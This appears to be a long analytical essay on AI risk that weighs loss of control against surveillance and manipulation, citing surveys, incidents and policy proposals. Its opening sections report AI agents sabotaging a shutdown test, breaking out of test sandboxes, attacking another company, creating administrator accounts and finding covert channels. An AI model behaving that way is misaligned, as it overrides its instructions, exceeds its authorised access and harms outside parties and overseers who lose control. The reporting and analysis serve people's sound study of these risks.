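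In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models would accept being turned off. A model had to solve simple maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they also told the model to finish the problems. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The test therefore seems better evidence that models can misjudge conflicting instructions than that they try to preserve themselves.

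For a long time nobody at OpenAI tried to shut the agents down, so they did not have to resist shutdown. Agents in training had used an improvised message board as early as May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents generated so much traffic that an internal service failed. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company failed to act on.

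The attack had already weakened greatly when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. A large group of agents, including all the most important coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Meanwhile, agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents came from a different model and used access keys that the earlier agents had left behind.

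Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it regained control fairly quickly. On 20 July it stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Five days later it ended all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked. The agents did not resist, but the late discovery shows that a developer can lose track of its own models even when no agent is hiding them.

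Anthropic's incidents also took a long time to come to light, as the earliest tests involved dated from April, at least three months before the company disclosed them. Anthropic then halted its outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one contractor was involved in incidents at all three companies. If so, safeguards at separate companies can fail for a common reason. But the contractor does not explain every incident, because OpenAI says its agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own environment.

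A later incident suggests that detection has improved more than intervention. On 20 September an agent in a training run at OpenAI got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before staff stepped in. The complaint also says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

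OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglects safety, and argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share. It has also announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.

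Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody has reported any harm to outsiders from the model. The decision shows that a company can still refuse to sell a model it does not trust, and that OpenAI had not solved the problem two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

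### Reasons to think the danger is small

In every publicly known case, people regained control. This is the best evidence against the more alarming interpretations of the events of 2026, though it leaves out any agent that has stayed hidden. The agents at OpenAI were not especially careful to hide from people, yet the company took more than a week to connect them with an attack on another firm.

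In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, and also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, so its rarer mistakes can do more damage. But Anthropic made both judgements before it disclosed the break-ins, and a company has an interest in rating its own product as low-risk.

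OpenAI says the agents in July ran without the safeguards its customers get because the test was meant to measure their full ability. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, attempts to break into outside systems became more than a hundred times rarer. A separate program that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself afterwards. They also offer little reassurance about research models, which tend to be a company's most capable and least restricted.

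Some outside experts blame OpenAI's staff more than its models. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University attributed the attack to OpenAI "being maybe a little sloppy" with its tests. A specialist at the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that such tests should be run on machines with no internet connection. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. But people who warn about loss of control already assume that safeguards will sometimes fail, and careless staff are one of the most likely reasons.

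In February 2026, before any of these disclosures, Bengio and colleagues reported that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. The attack on Hugging Face does not refute this conclusion, since the company shut the agents out within days.

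The events of 2026 make it much harder for sceptics to argue that AI systems only do what their makers and owners set them to do. Agents at a leading company broke into another firm against their instructions, and many acknowledged in writing that they were exceeding their task. The attack would, however, count as "deviation", the mildest band on Apollo Research's scale, because its effects fell far short of national consequences. Unauthorised action by AI systems is now well documented, but there is no known case in which people could not regain control.

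## What experts and the public worry about most

There are no past cases of permanent loss of control from which to estimate its probability, so people who want an estimate usually turn to surveys of AI researchers. The most cited of these surveys also covered authoritarian rule and manipulation, and both sides of the dispute can find support in the answers.

### Eleven scenarios

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. A subset of 1,345 participants rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next highest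 were manipulation of large-scale public opinion (79 per cent), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73 per cent), dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73 per cent) and worsening inequality (71 per cent).

Two of the scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals, and they ranked seventh and tenth by the share of participants who chose "extreme" concern. In the seventh, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its goals were badly set. In the tenth, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions. But for each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30 per cent of participants thought substantial or extreme concern was deserved.

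The researchers therefore worried more about how people use AI than about AI disobeying them. However, none of the eleven scenarios covers consumer manipulation, in which a firm steers its customers. Manipulating public opinion is closer to propaganda than to selling.

### The probability of extinction

Participants also estimated the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three wordings of the question, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives in full.

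| What would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the mean answer was higher among people asked specifically about loss of control, by more than chance would normally produce. Reading about a specific route to disaster may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

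The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that people choose round numbers and almost nobody answers 7 per cent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half answer 10 or higher. He puts the "real" median at about 8 per cent.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey question also covered severe disempowerment, so someone who expects humanity to survive but never again to decide anything important could also have given a high answer. A researcher who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship might even have counted that as severe disempowerment, in which case some of the "extinction" figure reflects fear of governments.

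### Concern is not probability

The 73 per cent for authoritarian control can't be compared with the 5 per cent for extinction, because the first is a share of respondents and the second is a probability. Grace and colleagues did not ask how likely authoritarian control is, so their survey can't show whether researchers think it more likely than extinction.

Ratings of concern also combine likelihood with severity, and Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate the two. Suppose a researcher sees a 95 per cent chance that deepfakes will do a given amount of damage, and a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe a thousand times as bad. The expected damage from the catastrophe is then more than fifty times as great (0.05 × 1,000 = 50, against 0.95). On a scale that runs only from "no concern" to "extreme concern", she might still give both the same rating, or rate deepfakes higher because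 she sees them every week.

Zvi thinks the two sets of answers contradict each other, because anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be extremely concerned about it. He suspects that people expressed concern partly for social reasons, or had today's AI in mind for one question and far more capable systems for the other. That may be true of many participants. But the concern question covered only thirty years, whereas two of the three extinction questions had no time limit. Someone who expects dangerous systems in the 2060s could report little concern and a high probability of extinction without contradicting themselves.

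After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54 per cent of participants called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Only 31 per cent thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published the next edition of the survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The median answer to the question about future AI advances in general rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

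The researchers had become only slightly more pessimistic. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. With all three wordings combined, the share who answered 10 per cent or more rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent, just enough to move the median up to 10 per cent.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or below and a quarter were 25 per cent or above. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which is an exaggeration, because most of these researchers put the probability above zero and below one half. The disagreement still matters for policy, because a measure that makes sense at 25 per cent may look wasteful at 1 per cent.

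All these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November 2026, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Opinion has probably shifted, but these are different surveys, so comparing them does not show precisely how much.

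### Who answers

Only 15 per cent of the researchers replied in 2023, and about 10 per cent in 2024. If those who replied were more worried than the rest, the results would overstate researchers' concern. For example, if half of the 15 per cent gave extinction a chance of at least 10 per cent, but only a quarter of the others would have, the share among all the researchers would be 29 per cent. AI Impacts tried to prevent such a bias by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations and paying participants $50, and it found no sign of a large bias when it checked.

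Prominent researchers were less likely to take part, but their answers were not very different. In 2023, 58 per cent of all participants saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. The share was 56 per cent among those whose work had more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent among those with at least twenty years in their field. The 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looked for names.

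A self-selected audience can give very different answers. When people at a public event at Harvard University answered almost the same extinction question, their median was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who go to a talk on existential risk are also not a representative sample of any wider population.

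Concern also varies with knowledge of the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who are least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade those who study them, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them.

AI researchers are not experts in forecasting either, as Grace and colleagues admit. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. Their record is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and theirs comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

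An average of many guesses can be accurate when people have independent information and their errors cancel out. A crowd can estimate the weight of an ox well because everyone can see the ox. AI researchers have read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. Their opinions are good evidence that the danger is not a fringe concern in their field, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

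### What the public says

In October 2025 Yahoo News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent said the same about AI destroying humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. Neither question about danger mentioned surveillance or manipulation, so the answers cannot show which harm people fear most.

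The order of people's worries depends heavily on the question. People can be sincerely concerned about a problem they rarely think about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

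Small changes in a question can also have very large effects on the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question gave the odds of some very unlikely events as examples, the estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. Without such examples, many people may use "1 per cent" to mean "hardly ever".

In "How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56 per cent of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25 per cent of AI experts. The two groups had similar levels of concern about people getting inaccurate information from AI, at 66 per cent of the public and 70 per cent of experts. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI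 risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, although many of their colleagues shared at least one of those concerns.

To compare the three harms fairly, pollsters would have to describe them as equally severe and occurring over the same period. "Companies use your data to show you advertisements" and "AI takes over the world" differ in so many ways that a preference between them is almost impossible to interpret. Pollsters might do better to ask people how likely each harm is to seriously affect their own country within twenty years, and then ask separately how bad that would be.

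### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

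Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

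Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing those harms too.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is close to statistically significant even after correcting for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error that allows for a fall of only about 0.2 points. The article's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore more accurate than its title.

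In all groups, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally, so here too the order of the harms depends on the question. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That is a reasonable summary of the likelihood and capability ratings, but not of the impact ratings.

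The participants were volunteers from a paid survey website, and they answered soon after reading five headlines. Years of alarming news might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and must choose which bills to work on. The critics of 2023 were largely worried about this kind of competition for attention. Richards and colleagues, for example, wrote about the attention of regulators rather than newspaper readers.

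*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible. To test for distraction in institutions, researchers could compare how research grants, parliamentary hearing hours and news articles were divided between the harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to allow for the release of ChatGPT six months earlier, which drew attention to AI harms of every kind.

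### Messages that move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on several themes with 1,063 respondents to find out which would get people to act. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction ranked last in every demographic group.

They suggest three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They also point out that Americans and others rarely searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicide.

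These results make it less likely that talk of extinction distracts the general public from other risks, because the message influenced hardly anyone. They are little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Someone convinced that extinction is the greatest danger may still prefer to sign a petition about schools, where a signature might achieve something. The test also took place before the disclosures of summer 2026. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, those months may be remembered as when fears of an AI catastrophe reached the wider public.

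Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, and most of the article is advice to people who share their fear. They recommend campaigning on jobs, relationships and mental health, in the hope that public pressure will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. Such campaigns would make present harms more prominent, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the rules that worried parents and workers demand may not prevent a loss of control. A law limiting how long children can talk to a chatbot, for example, would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test.

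## How priorities between the harms are argued

Surveys record what people worry about, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which harm to work on first. The answer can depend on whether it ranks the harms by probability, severity, reversibility or another measure.

### Present harm before speculative harm

Police have arrested people because software matched the wrong face, and we can check whether a new rule makes such arrests rarer, but not whether a research grant has made extinction less likely. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that when resources are shrinking, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on the urgent harms. But it also calls building superintelligence extremely risky until someone makes progress on misalignment, and supports continued research on the problem.

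This ranking depends on a forecast that now looks less plausible. In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician, and described AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. The growth in METR's time horizon and the attack on Hugging Face have since undermined both claims. The commentary also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Those researchers may still be right, but it is now harder to be confident that there is plenty of time.

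Richards and colleagues give a reason to wait that depends less on the pace of AI research. Before an AI system could do without people, machines would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and people could see each step towards that and intervene. But each step would also make somebody a lot of money, so people might see it happening and choose not to stop it.

Defenders of work on future risks often quote Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. The question appears in *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a set of answers by writers on AI safety. The analogy shows that being in the future does not make a harm matter less. However, scientists can measure the sea rising, so the analogy doesn't address the complaint that the evidence for extinction is thin. Certainty is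 a good reason to guarantee present harms a share of the effort, but not to give them all of it. The detentions in Xinjiang happened, but a permanent dictatorship is about as speculative as extinction, so certainty also separates state surveillance from loss of control less neatly than people assume.

### The greater stakes of extinction

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and colleagues accept that AI could bring wars and police states, but they think humanity would probably survive those and might not survive AI systems that took power permanently. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of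 times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why extinction might be much worse than any other catastrophe. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for a billion years. People who think that we owe nothing to those who will never exist can reject this and regard the second war as only slightly worse than the first.

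Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. This is a fair objection to combining a tiny probability with trillions of future people. But it does not apply to someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today and puts the risk at 5 per cent, which comes to 400 million expected deaths. The disagreement is then about whether 5 per cent is the right estimate. Richards and colleagues also ask why anyone who finds extinction plausible would not stop AI research altogether. They expect most researchers to be reluctant to accept that conclusion, but Scher and colleagues largely accept it for research that leads towards superintelligence.

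### Spending and neglect

An extra million dollars usually achieves more in a field that has little money, because the first researchers choose the most promising projects. People who fear loss of control have long called their field neglected. But *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, says the schools of thought behind this fear receive outsized resources. It cites a 2023 overview that put the foundation Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million.

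That figure is one funder's total over several years, and there seems to be no comparable total for work against AI surveillance or consumer manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 budget was about $430 million, but the agency also enforces competition law and pursues fraud in general, so only a small part of that money concerned AI. Claims that one of these causes gets too much money compared with the others are therefore mostly guesses.

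A more useful basis for setting priorities may be who else has a reason to do the work. An AI company loses business and faces lawsuits if its agents run out of control, so it will pay for some safety research unprompted. Firms that profit from deceptive pages and police forces that like their cameras have no such reason to change, so work against manipulation and surveillance depends more on outsiders. However, an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the damage from a global catastrophe, so it will probably spend too little on preventing one.

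### Harm that nobody can undo

If two harms are equally likely and equally bad, it makes sense to deal first with the one that nobody could reverse, because people can still correct a mistake about the other. This is usually an argument for putting extinction first. Scher and colleagues call extinction "more irreversible" than oppression because people would survive oppression. But the argument also applies to lock-in, because people who survived under a dictatorship that nobody could remove would have no chance to correct the mistake.

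Lock-in is still probably less final and less bad than extinction, because a regime that looks permanent may fall after a century, and its subjects' lives would have some good in them. A few people, however, think endless oppression would be worse than no future at all.

Irreversibility is also a reason to act early on systems that do little harm today. Cameras and linked databases usually outlast the government that bought them, and a parliament can refuse them more easily than a later one can take them away from a ruler who depends on them. Consumer manipulation is the easiest of the three harms to reverse. Amazon's customers got some of their money back, although people cannot recover the time they lose to an app.

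### An invented calculation

An expected-value calculation multiplies a loss by its probability, then by the share of that risk that some extra effort would remove. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A less probable and less severe harm can still deserve priority if the same effort would avert more expected harm. Suppose loss of control has a 1 per cent probability and would kill all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, and effort that cuts the risk by a thousandth averts 80,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that a permanent world dictatorship has a 0.5 per cent probability, and that living under it is half as bad as dying. The expected loss is then equivalent to 20 million deaths (0.005 × 8 billion × 0.5). If the same effort would cut this risk by a hundredth, perhaps because writing a law is easier than solving misalignment, it averts the equivalent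 of 200,000 expected deaths, so preventing the dictatorship takes priority.

| Assumptions | Deaths averted, loss of control | Equivalent averted, lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Effort cuts the lock-in risk by only a thousandth | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Effort cuts the loss-of-control risk by a hundredth | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Life under the dictatorship is a tenth as bad as dying | 80,000 | 40,000 |
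| Life under the dictatorship is as bad as dying | 80,000 | 400,000 |

With the other numbers fixed, lock-in remains a higher priority than extinction as long as life under the dictatorship is more than a fifth as bad as dying. Someone who values liberty highly will therefore rank lock-in and extinction differently from someone who mainly wants people to stay alive, even if they agree on every probability. Counting future generations does not automatically make extinction the higher priority, because a permanent dictatorship would harm them too.

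Including consumer manipulation in this calculation requires putting a price on a life. Suppose deceptive selling costs customers $50 billion a year and the same effort would cut that by a tenth. At $10 million a life, roughly what American agencies assume when they write safety rules, the $5 billion saved is worth 500 lives a year. Reaching 80,000 lives would take 160 years, but the saving is nearly certain and begins at once.

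### Why critics reject the arithmetic

Loi and colleagues object that such numbers give a false impression of precision. The probability that a coin lands heads comes from repeated tosses, whereas a probability of extinction comes from asking people what they think. The example supports this objection, since nobody has evidence that would distinguish a probability of a thousandth from one of a hundredth, and that difference alone reverses the ranking. A defender can reply that anyone who divides a budget between the harms relies on such numbers without writing them down. The calculation can help two people find where they disagree, but it is much less useful for deciding who is right.

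They also suspect that the method favours dangers with a short, simple path to disaster, though they admit that showing this bias would take empirical research. In their example of a longer path, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. The example resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and in both cases nobody has measured how strongly each step leads to the next.

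The objection from rights is harder to answer with better data. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, treat rights as limits on what anyone may do, however good the result. On this view, a government may not spy on innocent people merely because it expects that doing so would save lives. This is a strong argument against some remedies, but it does not help a parliament that already respects everyone's rights decide how to divide its research money. It does show that efforts to reduce present harms often do not compete for money, since a police force, for example, saves money when it ends an unlawful surveillance programme.

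Loi and colleagues go too far in concluding that genuine dialogue is impossible while one side gives overwhelming value to preventing extinction. The method they criticise ranked dictatorship first in the invented example, and would do so for anyone who accepted the numbers.

### Whether work on one harm helps with the others

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have some of the same causes. One is competition between firms. Another is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. They cite an American health system that wanted to direct care to the sickest patients and used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. This unintended result is the same kind of fault as specification gaming.

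Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fast.ai reply to the extinction statement, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about concern over extinction distracting from other harms. The survey experiments had found no consistent sign of this, and he thought campaigners on both sides had often benefited from each other's work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another sign that the two concerns can go together, because the company, known for its worries about loss of control, gave up government business over domestic surveillance.

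Outside audits are probably the best example of a shared remedy. Auditors have already found bias in face recognition, and with enough access they could also test whether a model deceives customers or evades its monitors. Limits on concentrated power give shoppers another seller and make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize control of a state. Disclosure also helps, although labels did little in the book experiment. The public learned about the tools American immigration officers use partly from contracts. If California's allegations are true, the public has heard about only some of OpenAI's incidents.

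Other remedies for one harm could worsen another. Limits on releasing models openly may protect monopolies, and better methods of making AI obey could help a dictator. Scher and colleagues propose that a council run their treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members, because a small group can change the rules quickly, but both governments already use AI to watch people.

### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

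The sharpest conflict comes from an argument that near-total surveillance might save civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities would not last long, because a few people want mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves.

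Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states get far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

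To illustrate the policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 a person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. The total, about $1.1 trillion, was slightly more than 1 per cent at 2019 exchange rates, but his point that states could afford it stands. He adds that states might need to have the system ready in advance, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

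Bostrom says that his argument gives one reason for more surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it might make oppression more likely. To limit that danger, he suggests a design that works only if several independent bodies give permission. He also lists narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

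*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that worldwide surveillance could itself lead to permanent totalitarian rule. The first objection is weaker because Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since a powerful enough weapon needs only one user. The second is much stronger, because if a worldwide surveillance system fell into the wrong hands, no rival states would remain and nobody could organise in private.

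Surveillance might not prevent catastrophic attacks. If one person in a million would destroy a city, the world has about 8,000 such people, and a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 80. A system that missed almost nobody would have to flag far more innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

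The panopticon is also aimed at individuals with terrible weapons, whereas the most capable AI models come from a few large companies. Monitoring everyone would be a poor way to find out what those companies are training.

### Watching computers instead of people

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so inspectors can monitor those buildings without monitoring people's homes. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes computing power as a potentially "uniquely impersonal" place to regulate AI. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could reveal a training run without any access to its data. In simulations, this method detected nearly all the runs that the operator did not disguise. The most effective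 disguise required about two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) similarly aims to catch dangerous training while protecting the privacy of law-abiding customers.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so the treaty would forbid new models on the scale of some that people already use. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect companies and universities but hardly any households. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests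 leaving consumer hardware out of such controls.

A power meter at a data centre is much less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the methods that enforce limits best also provoke the strongest political objections, and it repeats a warning that oppressive officials could misuse a register of who owns chips. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that goes well beyond chips, banning some kinds of research and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course creates more.

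The reply to Bostrom's critics is sound for now, but it may weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 16,000 chips today would take about 16 in ten years (16,000 ÷ 2¹⁰), and monitoring would have to extend to ordinary offices to detect it. Monitoring large chip clusters also offers no protection against the other two harms, since face recognition and a persuasive sales chatbot need far fewer chips.

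### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has already put rules on all three harms into one law, the AI Act. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, the law has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The bans cover manipulative systems, social scoring and some uses of biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical features).

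The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude lawful persuasion, as well as manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The chatbot that hid its reasons for praising sponsored books would probably be legal under this rule, because a disappointing book is not a significant harm, though ordinary consumer law might still forbid it.

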